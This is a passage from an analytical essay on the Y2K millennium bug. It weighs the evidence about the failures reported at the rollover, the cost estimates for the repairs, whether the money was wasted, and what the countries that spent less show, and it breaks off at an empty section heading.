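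Some aviation systems had brief faults. Wind-shear alert systems warn of sudden changes in wind near the ground, which can bring down a landing aircraft. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem recorded faults in these systems at eight US sites, while Thomas names six, including Denver, Atlanta and Chicago O'Hare. The systems displayed an error message, technicians restarted the computers, and the last one was working again in just over two hours. In Britain, the equipment that reports runway visibility ran a routine check against a master computer at 4 a.m., found that their dates didn't match and shut down. Thomas, who audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic control service, says there was never any risk, since the weather was fine and nobody was flying that morning.

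Most financial failures caused delays of a day or less. A fault at a bank delayed 50 million dollars of payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, by one day. One Medicare contractor received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099 and had to send them back. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago transferred 700,000 dollars in tax payments a day late. The failure at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange is harder to classify, because the Senate committee's report describes it as an "outage" in the body and as a miscalculation of option prices in the appendix.

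In one minor failure, a New York video shop charged a customer $91,250, as if they had kept a film for 100 years.

### Fifteen reactors that probably did not shut down

Many of these incidents appear in a list of 33 that Thomas published in 2017. The list needs checking before defenders of the repairs quote it whole, because he took much of it from web pages and an internet forum on computer risks. His footnote for the first entry, "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, cites a news page that had already disappeared.

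The Senate committee's list, compiled within two months of the rollover, has no reactor shutdowns. It includes seven US nuclear plants with minor faults in systems unrelated to safety, which staff quickly fixed, two Spanish stations with problems in non-critical computers, several Japanese plants with faults mainly in monitoring and data systems, and a Ukrainian plant that lost 45 per cent of its output. These are the same four countries as in the claim of 15 shutdowns, and roughly the same number of plants. Most likely, somebody misreported faults at about 15 plants as 15 shutdowns. Grid operators in four countries would also have found it hard to hide the loss of 15 reactors in one night. Nextgov (2007), reprinting a Federal Computer Week story from January 2000, mentions a Wisconsin power plant that shut down briefly, but does not call it nuclear.

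Two other dramatic entries, a pumping station that cut off Istanbul's oil and power cuts in Hawaii, are also missing from the Senate committee's list. The more ordinary entries are much better supported. Both lists include the 800 slot machines that stopped in Delaware, the British birth certificates dated 1900 and the payroll trouble at Berlin's German Opera. The opera's software lost a minus sign, an error IBM's guide had described, so it took a child born in 1995 for a 95-year-old and denied the parents a family subsidy.

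The Senate committee's list probably includes some faults that Y2K did not cause. The committee could not verify each incident or attribute it to Y2K, and in January 2000 people were quick to blame any computer fault on the date. The list includes railway gates in Shiloh that "went down without reason" and a fault in Minneapolis's emergency telephone line on 30 January that came from a system upgrade.

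### Why nobody knows the true number

It is certainly too short in others. Britain, Australia, Canada, Germany and Norway were among the 32 countries that had officially reported no incidents, but the Senate committee's appendix has entries for all five. Ticket machines failed on public transport in Tasmania and South Australia, prison door systems failed in British Columbia, and cash registers failed at 7-Eleven shops in Norway. Surveys found that about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain had suffered computer failures.

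The committee noted that organisations had no incentive to report faults. Its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, predicted that later faults would be scattered and that few people would bother to report them. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) also thought that many more glitches had probably occurred and that operators had fixed them before they became public.

The satellite failure also nearly went undisclosed. On the evening it happened, Pentagon officials repeatedly told reporters that the military had no Y2K problems worldwide. Hamre later said that he and others had not yet heard about the failure. According to CBS News (2000), he also said that the department disclosed it only because the Clinton administration had promised to be open about Y2K.

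Under-reporting undermines the claim that nothing happened, but it gives little support to the claim that something terrible did, because customers notice a blackout or a closed bank whether or not anyone reports it. The failures that stayed hidden must mostly have been small. The important exception is systems that kept running but gave wrong answers, like the one in the nine hospitals, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

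### Setting the clock forward

Testing a system with its clock set to the end of 1999 avoids the prevention paradox, because it shows what the system would have done without repairs. Thomas reports several such results, some second-hand. Others come from John Koskinen, who led the White House's Y2K work, and from US aviation officials, in *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), a newsletter from the National Communications System, the US body responsible for emergency telecommunications.

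| System | What testers found | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysler's Sterling Heights assembly plant, mid-1997 | The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks could not have supported the payroll | Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton |
| A Swedish nuclear reactor, mid-1998 | The computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down | A website that Thomas cites |
| Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile, 1998 | A fault in the field equipment would have stopped it from firing back | The Ministry of Defence, in The Times |
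| The Millennium Dome in London | So many errors at midnight that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them | The head of the Dome's Y2K project, to Thomas |
| Los Angeles County's systems | About 60 per cent would have stopped | The county, as Koskinen relayed it |
| Lifts | No problem after about a year of testing | Koskinen |
| Aircraft in flight, 1997 | No fault that threatened safety, though ground systems had some | The US Federal Aviation Administration |

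The last two rows matter as much as the others. Heathrow Airport had told Thomas it would have to close if its lifts failed, so lifts were a serious worry until somebody tested them. Testers who looked for faulty chips in equipment often found the fault in the ordinary software that controlled it. Koskinen gave the example of runway lights, which did not depend on the date, although the computer that set their cycle did.

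The Chrysler result is the most convincing of the dramatic ones, because a named executive described what happened at a named plant. The Swedish result is weaker, because the account that Thomas repeats identifies neither the utility nor the reactor. Nuclear plants are also generally designed to shut down when something is wrong, so the result would have been lost electricity and some disruption, but no accident. None of these tests shows how long staff would have needed to work around the failure, which determines whether a fault is a nuisance or a disaster.

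The accounts are also selective, because people repeat alarming test results but rarely report that a payroll system kept working. Most of them therefore cannot show how common failures were. Thomas also says that his own consultants found an error on BP's oil platforms serious enough to justify the company's whole Y2K programme, and that the US Coast Guard found faults that would have made ships lose steering. Both may well be true, but we cannot tell how many platforms and ships had no faults.

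Visa's figures avoid this problem because Visa counted the terminals that failed. By early 1997 banks were issuing cards that expired in 2000, and a tenth of terminals could not handle them. That affected 1.3 million outlets worldwide, some 40,000 of them in Britain. These failures showed up without anyone setting a clock forward, because customers were already using the cards at unrepaired terminals. Visa asked its member banks to temporarily stop issuing cards with a 00 expiry date, then prepared monthly fines for banks whose terminals still failed. Without repairs, about one shop in ten would have turned away valid cards, and the number of such cards was growing every month.

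In DVIDS's *Y2K*, an article from the US military's news service, the official in charge of the Pentagon's repairs said that 18 months of testing had uncovered almost as many leap-year faults as rollover faults. Thomas's teams, by contrast, never found a leap-year fault on a personal computer, perhaps because the military had much more specialised software. The official expected 29 February to be as uneventful as 1 January, and it was, but neither quiet day shows whether the repairs prevented serious failures or few would have happened anyway.

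### Systems that nobody repaired

A still better test would have been to leave some working systems unrepaired on purpose and see whether they failed. One story of this kind appears in *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an explainer that Slate published in early 2000. It says that one state applied no fixes to three of its computers, which shut down when their clocks reached 1 January 2000. The article names neither the state nor a source, and the story's origin remains untraced. The Senate committee's list covers many state and local systems, but nothing in it matches the story.

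Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence for the article's suggestion that disaster might have followed if nobody had fixed power grids, defence computers and hospital equipment. The article does not say what the three machines did, or whether somebody got them working again by resetting the date. They could have been desktop computers in a back office.

Systems whose owners had not installed available upgrades are better evidence than the supposed experiment. CyberCash, which made card-payment software, had offered merchants a free upgrade, and those who did not install it charged customers more than once for the same purchase. In some cases, Thomas says, the charge was repeated every day until somebody installed the fix. Shops that had not updated the ICVerify program could not settle their card sales after closing time. A small trucking firm in Portland had not upgraded its BizWorks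 software and lost access to all its accounting information. In Kazakhstan, the systems controlling air conditioning and lifts in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades.

The two card-payment programs come close to a controlled comparison. For each, many merchants ran the same program on the same night, some with the upgrade and some without, and the reported trouble was among those without it. This shows that the fault was real and that the upgrade fixed it. The harm was modest because merchants whose program failed in January 2000 could then install the upgrade, which was available only because the supplier had written it beforehand.

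Some organisations did very little and had no trouble. Education Week (2000) quoted the deputy director of a service centre in Huntsville, Texas, that processed information for about 59 school districts: "We didn't really prepare a whole lot." The centre had installed minor updates, and most of its equipment was fairly new and had arrived without the fault. It is a poor example of an unrepaired system because the manufacturers had done the repairs before delivery. The same is true of many organisations that thought they had done nothing.

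### How much to trust the people who ran the repairs

The strongest statements about what would have happened come from people with a stake in the answer. The National Communications System's newsletter noted that those who called the work necessary were the ones who had "conducted or presided over" it. Thomas had run Deloitte's Y2K services, and utility companies told the Senate that their own measures had prevented widespread failures. Harris Miller, who headed an information technology trade association, described the choice to Congress as "either fix the software or suffer the consequences" (*Information Industry Assesses Y2K Remediation*, 2000). He offered the spy satellite as proof, but the repair itself had disabled the ground station.

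Koskinen's best-known claim is that if people had done nothing more after early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000. But according to a British parliamentary briefing from December 1996, which Thomas quotes, the Exchange had already finished its own project, after seven years and 30 million dollars. The claim is therefore wrong if it refers to the Exchange's own computers, though it can still be right about the banks, brokers and telephone companies on which the Exchange depended.

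These witnesses were also the people who had seen the test results, so their accounts should not be ignored. Their admissions deserve the most weight because they went against the witnesses' own interests. Koskinen said that most embedded chips had turned out not to depend on the date. Bruce McConnell, who directed the International Y2K Cooperation Center, conceded that experts might have overestimated the risk to power, telecommunications and air traffic "by a little bit". Claims based on a count, such as Visa's about terminals, deserve less weight, and general declarations that the money was well spent deserve the least.

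The evidence supports the claim that many business systems would have failed without repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely. The Visa terminals, the Racal terminals, the neglected upgrades and Los Angeles County's estimate also support the claim. The systems at risk handled payroll, billing, benefits and card payments. Some would have stopped, and others would have kept running but produced wrong figures.

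The evidence on power and water is much thinner, and officials disagreed. Bill Richardson, the US energy secretary, said that millions of Americans could have lost heat and power if utilities had not fixed their systems. McConnell said that digital computers in such services mostly supplied information to managers, so their failure could "gum up the works" but the service kept running. His organisation's final report said that where infrastructure did have Y2K problems, operators handled them without disrupting the public. McConnell's account fits the incidents better, since the faults at the seven American nuclear plants on the Senate committee's list were outside the safety systems. But American utilities had spent heavily before January, so their record cannot show what would have happened without that spending.

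There is no evidence in the record that failures would have cascaded from one organisation to the next. The closest case on the Senate committee's list is a report of "cascading failures in transmission lines" around four places in Pakistan, which the committee did not confirm as a Y2K fault. The failures that did happen did not spread. The Racal terminals inconvenienced thousands of shops, but there is no report that they stopped any other system. This is only weak evidence that a cascade was unlikely, because each fault occurred while the systems around it were working. A cascade would have needed many failures at once, and the tests could not reproduce that because testers set the clock forward on one plant or one network at a time.

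## How much was spent, and what did the money buy?

Whether the repairs were worth making depends on their cost and the failures they prevented, and both are uncertain. Cost estimates range from $65 billion to $225 billion for the United States and from $200 billion to $500 billion for the world, partly because they counted different things.

The best-known figure for American spending, about $100 billion or $365 per resident, comes from Brown and Campbell's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), a Commerce Department report published six weeks before the rollover. The figure rests on two estimates. Federal Reserve staff used costs that companies had reported to the stock market regulator to estimate private spending at $50 billion for 1998 to 2000. They added $10 billion for the federal government and $5 billion for state and local governments. The market research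 firm International Data Corporation (IDC) surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses and estimated $114 billion for 1995 to 2001.

The two estimates look far apart only because they cover different years. For 1998 to 2000, IDC estimated $66 billion and the Federal Reserve $65 billion. The close match is partly luck, since the Federal Reserve staff thought their figure was too low. But the match makes the Commerce total more credible than a single survey would.

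| Who estimated it | Area | Billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | US | 65 | 1998–2000; business share drawn from company filings |
| Brown and Campbell | US | about 100 | 1995–2001; they were confident only of a range from 50 to 150 |
| IDC, October 1999 | US | 114 | 1995–2001; computer costs, without legal fees or chips in other equipment |
| IDC, later project | US | 134 | The American part of its world total |
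| Gartner | US | 150–225 | No breakdown published with the figure |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | World | 200 | Private organisations only |
| IDC, later project | World | 320 | All countries |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | 500 | No breakdown published with the figure |

US government spending, about 8.5 billion dollars, is the best documented part of these totals. But according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, the estimate was only 2.3 billion in February 1997 and had reached 8.7 billion by mid-1999, after rising 1.2 billion in three months.

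### Why there is no firm total

Organisations never agreed on how to count Y2K spending. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that many multiplied their lines of program code by a standard price, often a dollar a line. Others added up invoices. Accountants also could not easily separate Y2K work from ordinary maintenance, because the same programmers often did both.

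Large round estimates were also circulating before most of the money was spent. In April 1998, Edward Kelley of the Federal Reserve told senators that American businesses would spend at least $50 billion and that the worldwide cost could exceed $300 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed Official Calls Year 2000 Bug 'Real and Serious'*. These early forecasts may have influenced later totals of about the same size.

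Australia's figures show how uncertain such totals can be. The official estimate for the whole economy was 12 billion Australian dollars, while the federal government's programme cost 544 million. If that estimate is right, everyone else together spent about 21 times as much as the federal government. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that the estimate was probably too high, because the federal government is a big part of the economy and had been more systematic about repairs than anyone else.

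In the United States, the Commerce total implies that everyone else spent about 11 times as much as the federal government. The same ratio in Australia would give a total of about 6.4 billion, roughly half the official 12 billion. This is only a rough check, because banks and telephone companies depend on computers more than most government departments do, and the American federal figure includes a very large military. Quiggin had also been writing newspaper columns against the spending since 1998, so he was hardly neutral. Still, nobody seems to have published calculations to support the official figure.

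### The price of a line of code

In 1996, repairing business software on mainframes, the large central computers of big organisations, cost an estimated one to two dollars per line of code. People expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above four dollars by 1998. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the price instead fell to a few cents because automated tools became very good at finding and correcting dates.

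The railway company Union Pacific had 7,000 programs containing 12 million lines of code. It estimated that converting them would take 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year, which is a rate of 60 lines an hour. At the 1996 price of $1 to $2 a line, the work would have cost $12 million to $24 million. At three cents a line, it would have cost $360,000.

Total spending fell much more slowly. IDC put US spending at $31.9 billion in 1998 and $28.9 billion in 1999. One reason is that most of the cost was in finding errors and testing the repairs, as Brown and Campbell noted, and staff still had to run the repaired programs. The tools were also no use for a controller sealed inside a pump.

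The fall in price means any total that assumes a dollar per line is too high for work done late. It also means that some early spending paid for knowledge that others used for free. Early starters tested power stations, lifts and chemical plants to find which parts contained date-sensitive chips, and late starters could read the results. This complicates any comparison between countries that spent a lot and countries that spent little.

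### Repairs, replacements and by-products

Much of the money bought new computers. The state of Georgia replaced two-thirds of its systems, according to Route Fifty's *Feds now find themselves defending success on Y2K* (2000), and the US Postal Service rebuilt its entire information infrastructure. Federal agencies planned to spend some of their emergency Y2K funds on personal computers and network equipment.

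How much of this spending was a cost of Y2K depends on what the organisation would have bought anyway. Suppose a company planned to replace its payroll system in 2002 for 10 million dollars, but bought it in 1999 because of the date problem. Its Y2K budget would show the full 10 million, but the extra cost is roughly the return the company gave up by paying three years early, about 1.8 million dollars at 7 per cent a year. That estimate does not subtract any gain from having the better system sooner.

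Nobody knows how much of the total was early replacement of this kind. The Senate committee reported that a large percentage of Y2K spending came from existing computer budgets, which suggests that the extra cost was well below the headline figures. Y2K projects also took on unrelated work. Ireland's state auditor found in *Year 2000 Compliance Projects* that managers at the tax authority had accepted requests for new program features without properly assessing how they would affect cost, schedule or risk.

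Even when organisations repaired old systems instead of replacing them, the work had lasting benefits. Most had never had a complete list of their computer systems, and many found duplicates they could scrap instead of fixing. Some documented old programs for the first time. According to GAO, the US Social Security Administration kept its Y2K rule that people who did not write a program must be responsible for testing it. Companies learned which suppliers they could not do without, and governments wrote and rehearsed contingency plans.

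Two larger claims are harder to assess. Slate reported that some experts credit Y2K preparations with keeping New York's communications running after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not name them. It also cited the economists Devashish Mitra and Priya Ranjan, who argue that American companies looking for affordable programmers turned to Indian firms such as Infosys and Wipro and stayed with them afterwards. This probably did not benefit American programmers who lost work as a result.

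By-products reduce the net cost of the repairs but cannot justify all of it. A company that only wanted a list of its computers could have got one for far less.

### Did the spending make firms more valuable?

The US stock market regulator required listed companies to disclose their Y2K costs from autumn 1998, which gave researchers an unusual set of figures on computer spending. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, a paper in Management Science, used the episode to dispute the charge of overspending, arguing that companies that renewed their systems may have positioned themselves to use new e-business applications.

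The share prices of 476 large American companies fit that argument at first sight. The test was a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with several others at once:

Market value = *a* + *b*₁ × book value + *b*₂ × earnings + *b*₃ × Y2K spending

The coefficient *b*₃ is the additional market value associated with each additional dollar of Y2K spending, among companies with the same book value and earnings. It was about $62 in March 1999 and about $27 a year later, and it stayed at or above that level through 2002, after technology shares had collapsed.

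A return of 62 dollars on every dollar is too high to be believable, because if the spending itself had caused it, any company could have multiplied its money by spending more. The coefficient probably reflects other differences between companies. Many large firms used the deadline to install enterprise systems, which replace separate accounting, stock and ordering programs with one shared database. They also retrained staff and reorganised their work, and accounting rules do not record that effort as an asset. Adding research spending to the regression cut the 1999 figure from 62 to 45.

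Correcting old code does not make a company more productive, so any real gain must have come mainly from the replacements. The share prices are therefore weak evidence of how much damage the repairs prevented.

There is no sign that the spending had a large effect on the economy as a whole. Kelley had expected the work to take a tenth of a percentage point off American growth in each of two years. After business investment began to fall in 2000, some people suspected that Y2K purchases had inflated the preceding boom. *Was Y2K behind the business investment boom and bust?* concluded that this was unlikely, given the size and timing of the spending, but noted that solid data were lacking.

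### How much was wasted?

In January 2000, IDC estimated that the world had overspent on Y2K repairs by about $70 billion. John Gantz, the firm's chief research officer, called part of this a "hype tax". Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* contains the breakdown.

| Item | US, billions of dollars | World, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries for extra staff at New Year | 2.7 | 6.5 |
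| Contingency planning | 8.6 | 19.9 |
| Repairs | 20–30 | 40–50 |
| Total | 31–41 | 66–76 |

The decimals suggest more precision than the method could provide. According to Hoffman and King's *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (2000), IDC arrived at the American figure by comparing US spending and results with those of other countries, so the figure is only as good as that comparison, which has problems. The first two items also depend on hindsight. Paying technicians to staff a command centre over a quiet weekend looks wasteful afterwards, but the money was no more wasted than the wages of a fire brigade that gets no calls.

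Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems at the University of North Texas who had served on several Y2K technical committees, replied that the waste was lower than on a normal computer project. He wrote that about 25 per cent of such projects deliver nothing, and that 25 per cent of IDC's worldwide total would be almost 71 billion dollars, well above the 41 billion wasted. But the 41 billion was for the United States alone, and it was 31 per cent of IDC's American total of 134 billion, which is above his benchmark. The low end of IDC's range for the waste, 31 billion, was 23 per cent of that total, slightly below the benchmark.

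Kappelman later told Slate that 80 to 90 per cent of the money was "right on target", a figure that Slate treated as a guess. By IDC's total for American spending, that would mean 13 to 27 billion dollars was wasted. So the best-known critic and the best-known defender were not very far apart, and both thought that most of the money was well spent. Quiggin, by contrast, accepted that the repairs prevented some minor problems but thought most of the spending specifically on Y2K was wasted.

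People inside companies mostly defended their budgets. Hoffman and King asked a dozen senior executives and computer managers whether American companies had overspent, and they answered with a firm no. These people had approved or spent the money themselves. One manager, who would speak to Computerworld only anonymously, had told senior colleagues that they were overspending. They had reprimanded him, and he had gone back to writing "contingency plans, and double-contingency plans ad nauseam".

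### The evaluation that nobody carried out

Brown and Campbell described the choice facing a single firm. Repair makes sense if it costs less than the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage the failure would do. Repairs are imperfect, though, and some experts found that 5 to 10 per cent of software was still defective after correction and extensive checks. The relevant figure is therefore how far the repair lowers the probability:

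Net benefit = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D* + *B* − *C*

Here *p*₀ is the chance of failure without the repair, *p*₁ the chance with it, *D* the damage from a failure, *B* the value of any by-products and *C* the cost of the work, excluding anything the firm would have bought anyway.

Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of failure from 40 per cent to 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but for the damage we can use the Senate committee's range for a critical system, $20,000 to $3.5 million. Ignoring by-products, the repair prevents an expected loss of $7,200 at the low end, so most of the money is wasted, and $1.26 million at the high end, which makes it a bargain. The fault and the repair are the same in both cases, so no single verdict on "the Y2K spending" can be right for every system.

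An evaluation would have needed to estimate the cost of repair, the chance of failure and the likely damage for a fair sample of systems. Investigators could have estimated the cost from budgets, checked against earlier replacement plans, and the chance of failure from test records, including the tests that found nothing. Damage would have been the hardest to estimate, because they would have had to ask how long staff would have taken to work around each failure, then add the harm to customers and suppliers, which a firm has little reason to count. In early 2000 much of this evidence still existed, but the bodies best placed to collect it were closing. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close a day later.

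No government appears to have compared the costs of its Y2K repairs with the benefits. The Senate committee defended the spending based on what it had known beforehand and did not measure the actual return. GAO's September 2000 review drew management lessons and recommended that Congress consider creating a chief information officer for the federal government, according to Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000). In Australia, Quiggin found a 17-page report and a press release, neither of which tried to compare costs with benefits.

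Britain came closest to a formal review, but ministers had set its direction in advance. In January 2000 a minister told Parliament that a review across government would capture the "lessons and benefits" of the work, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of debates. The resulting paper, the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action: Realising the Benefits of Y2K* (2000), has chapters on essential services, communications and small businesses, among other subjects, but none on whether the spending was worth it. When an MP asked in November 2000 how effective the arrangements had been, the minister responsible, Margaret Beckett, cited the paper and said the country's escape "did not happen by accident" (Hansard, 2000).

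State auditors examined Y2K programmes in Ireland and Australia, but they reported in 1999 or earlier, before the rollover. They could check whether agencies were managing the work properly, but they could not compare the spending with its results.

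## Do countries that spent less show that the money was wasted?

Without a proper evaluation, people who wanted a verdict compared countries, as IDC and Quiggin did. The columnist who writes *City Insider*, WatersTechnology's financial industry column, applauded Italy and Russia for waiting until something broke, and reckoned they had saved their taxpayers "squillions of Lira or Rubles".

The argument has four steps:

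1. Italy, Russia, South Korea and some other countries did little about Y2K.
2. They came through the rollover as well as the United States and Britain, which did a great deal.
3. The United States and Britain would therefore have come through just as well if they had done little.
4. So their extra spending bought nothing.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about what happened, so anyone can check them against the record. Step 3 holds only if Italy's quiet New Year shows what would have happened in America without repairs.

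### What the low spenders did

Italy matters most to the argument because it was a large, rich country. Its government started late. According to a paper from ARERA, the Italian energy regulator, the national Year 2000 Committee was founded on 6 August 1998, and its tasks included making sure that electricity, telephone and transport companies were ready. According to Quiggin, the official body did not meet until February 1999. Its head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A bill before the Italian Senate set aside 5 billion lire for 1999, about 2.6 million euros, in connection with local committees that were to survey readiness. Britain's awareness agency alone had a budget of 17 million pounds.

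The Italian state mainly produced an emergency plan. Ministers approved it in October 1999, and the Gazzetta Ufficiale (1999), the country's official journal, printed an updated version on 11 December. The plan treats the date change as a kind of foreseeable natural disaster and deals mostly with police, fire brigades and prefects. A crisis unit in Rome was to be fully running by 15 December. Italy also intended from the start to learn from other countries. The unit was to stay in touch with its counterparts abroad, since news of similar failures and of how others had dealt with them might be very useful.

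The Italian authorities also limited what could go wrong on New Year's Eve. The Irish Times' *Italians unfazed by forecasts of millennium bug Armageddon* reported that Italy had cut air traffic to 80 per cent of normal and would halt 48 long-distance trains just before midnight.

Large Italian companies did more to prepare than their government. The insurer Unipol tested its whole system in mid-year on an enlarged mainframe, in a test environment with the date set to 2000, and spent the last months checking programs and simulating data transfers. It put the cost at about 2 billion lire, or a million euros. Telecom Italia had upgraded all its software and declared itself ready, but according to The Irish Times' *Telecom Italia bills for 1900*, it still sent out a bill for the first two months of 1900, which it called an isolated case.

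Robin Guenier (2000), who ran the British campaign group Taskforce 2000, wrote after the rollover that the Italian and Spanish governments had been less publicly active than the American and British ones, but that they and their large corporations "certainly didn't ignore Y2K". In November 1999 his group had advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the New Year, but the Italian companies' own accounts fit his later view. Italy's government did little until late, but its big firms did a fair amount.

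Russia and Eastern Europe are better described as having done little. Quiggin says that Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem because they had more pressing ones, and Guenier, on the other side of the argument, agrees that action there and in Russia was limited. Britain's defence ministry tried to work with Russia on military systems, and the European Union assisted nuclear power plants in Eastern Europe, according to the UK Government. It is unclear how much the Russians did themselves, since the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted that it had struggled to get accurate information about preparations abroad.

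The case for including South Korea is very weak. An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, mentions that people cite South Korea and Russia as countries that "got away with doing little", but it gives no evidence of what South Korea did or failed to do. Thomas's list of failures includes two from South Korea: about 900 homes in Pyeongchon lost heating, and a provincial court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. Without a record of the repairs, we can't tell whether these faults slipped through a serious effort or resulted from neglect.

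The United States and Britain did a lot to prepare for Y2K. American federal agencies had coordinated their work on the problem since 1995. The British government had to check more than 300,000 critical systems, and its defence ministry alone had 1,350 people working on the problem at the peak.

### Spending per telephone

The International Y2K Cooperation Center answered the critics with its Y2K Spending Index, which divided each country's Y2K spending by its number of telephone lines. The Center used telephone lines as a substitute for computers and other digital systems, which nobody had counted in each country. The spending estimates came from IDC and covered 50 countries. Thomas reproduces three of the Center's examples.

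| Country | Y2K spending | Telephone lines, 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | about $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | about $38 |

(The rounded American figures give $198; the Center presumably used more exact ones.)

The United States spent nearly 14 times as much as Italy, but it also had between six and seven times as many telephone lines. Per line, Italy spent about half as much as the United States, which is much more than the sceptics' argument implies. The Center concluded that the real range of spending was much smaller than it appeared. That is true of the three countries in the table, but across all 50 the index still ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a 159-fold difference.

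The Center gave three reasons for the remaining differences. Countries that depended more on computers spent proportionately more because having more connections between systems made the work more complicated. Some countries' costs were easier to see than others'. Finally, late starters paid less for the same work.

The number of telephones is a poor proxy for the number of computers. According to The Irish Times, 7.9 per cent of Italians used the internet at the end of 1999, against 39.3 per cent of Americans. In populations of about 57 million and 273 million, that is 4.5 million users in Italy and 107 million in the United States. The same spending comes to roughly $550 per internet user in Italy and $320 in the United States, which makes Italy the bigger spender. Internet users are no better as a measure, because their number is a poor guide to the mainframes in banks and ministries,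 where much of the work was. Since the ranking reverses when the measure changes, it cannot settle which country did more.

The label "1999" on the spending figures causes a second problem, which favours the sceptics. IDC later put American spending over the whole period at $134 billion, or about $780 per telephone line. That is about four times the $34 billion in the index. If the $34 billion covers only 1999, the index omits most American spending, because the Americans started early. Italy started late, so 1999 may account for most of its spending. The real gap between the two countries could therefore be anywhere from twofold to eightfold.

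Even a perfect index could not show that the money was needed. The Center found that spending was roughly proportional to dependence on technology, but either necessary repairs or waste could produce that pattern. If auditors had demanded a worthless certificate for every computer, countries with more computers would have spent more on certificates.

The index is more useful as evidence against the claim that English-speaking countries panicked while others stayed calm. Quiggin's contrast between English-speaking countries and the rest is too simple, because Sweden had the highest figure and some analysts thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States.

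At Italy's rate in the index, $97 a line, the United States would have spent about $17 billion in 1999 instead of $34 billion. The comparison can support an argument about whether the other $17 billion was necessary, but it is not evidence that a rich country could have spent nothing.

### What a quiet day can hide

Countries that spent less avoided large failures about as well as the others. Quiggin points out that Eastern Europe was evidently unaffected by the time midnight approached New York, and the only Slovenian mishap he mentions is a weekly magazine with the wrong publication date. No national breakdown followed later in the year either, and a blackout would have been obvious within minutes.

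So many small failures went unreported that Italy could have had three times as many billing errors as Britain without the difference appearing in the incident lists.

Some unprepared places seem to have done worse. Thomas's list includes Italian courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a hundred years. Keith Rankin (2000), a New Zealand columnist writing five days after the rollover, said that The Gambia had major problems on the night, though he did not describe them. The British government's report gives the most useful example, because it concerns one kind of equipment in many countries. Britain's Meteorological Office had warned other weather services about faulty instruments and spent over a million pounds replacing some of them. A number of countries that ignored its advice had failures at the rollover. The report does not name the countries or say how serious the failures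 were, and the government was praising its own work. Still, the example comes close to the comparison needed, between countries that heeded a warning and countries that did not, and it counts against the sceptics.

The absence of large failures is decent evidence against a high risk of breakdown, but weaker evidence against a lower one. If ten countries made no repairs and each had a 25 per cent chance of a serious national breakdown, all ten would escape only about 6 per cent of the time. If each had a 10 per cent chance, all ten would escape about 35 per cent of the time, and a government might well pay a lot to avoid a risk of that size. The calculation also treats the countries as separate trials. If all ten ran the same corrected software, they were closer to one trial than to ten.

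The comparison counts heavily against the strongest forecasts. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy. Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages to cost $US1.1 trillion* reported that a CIA official, Lawrence Gershwin, told the same committee to expect "significant" failures in Russia, Ukraine, China and Indonesia. If unprepared countries had been almost certain to break down, at least one should have.

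### When one country pays for a fix that two countries use

If American spending helped to protect Italy, the fact that Italy was fine does not show that America would have been fine had it spent less. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Countries A and B both run the same billing program. If nobody corrects it, each country will lose $100 million. Writing the correction costs $30 million, and installing it costs each country $1 million. A pays for the correction and shares it with B, so A spends $31 million, B spends $1 million, and neither has any failures. Together they have spent $32 million and avoided losses of $200 million, but an observer who compares the two countries will conclude that A wasted $30 million.

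Now suppose instead that the fault was harmless.

| | The fault was dangerous | The fault was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A's spending | $31 million | $31 million |
| B's spending | $1 million | $1 million |
| Losses in each country after the fix | 0 | 0 |
| Losses in each country if A had not paid for the fix | $100 million | 0 |

An observer can see only the first three rows, and they are identical. Whether the money was well spent or wasted depends on the last row, which describes something that did not happen.

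Let *L*(1) be a country's losses when the correction exists and *L*(0) its losses when it does not. The benefit to A is *L*ₐ(0) − *L*ₐ(1), which is $100 million if the fault was dangerous. Comparing the countries gives *L*ᵦ(1) − *L*ₐ(1), which is zero whether or not the fault was dangerous. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment given to one subject changes the outcome for another. A drug trial would have the same problem if patients taking the drug shared some of it with patients taking the placebo.

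Rankin argued in the first week of January 2000 that American companies designed most of the world's hardware and software, so many of the problems that Americans fixed were fixed worldwide. The Conversation makes the same reply to the sceptics.

The example cannot show that the spending was justified, because it would work just as well if the fault were harmless. It also applies only to things that countries share. A correction to a word processor reaches every country where people use it, but a correction to a payroll program that a Chicago bank wrote for itself does not help anyone in Milan. Much of the American money went into custom software like the bank's.

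### Evidence that the repairs spread

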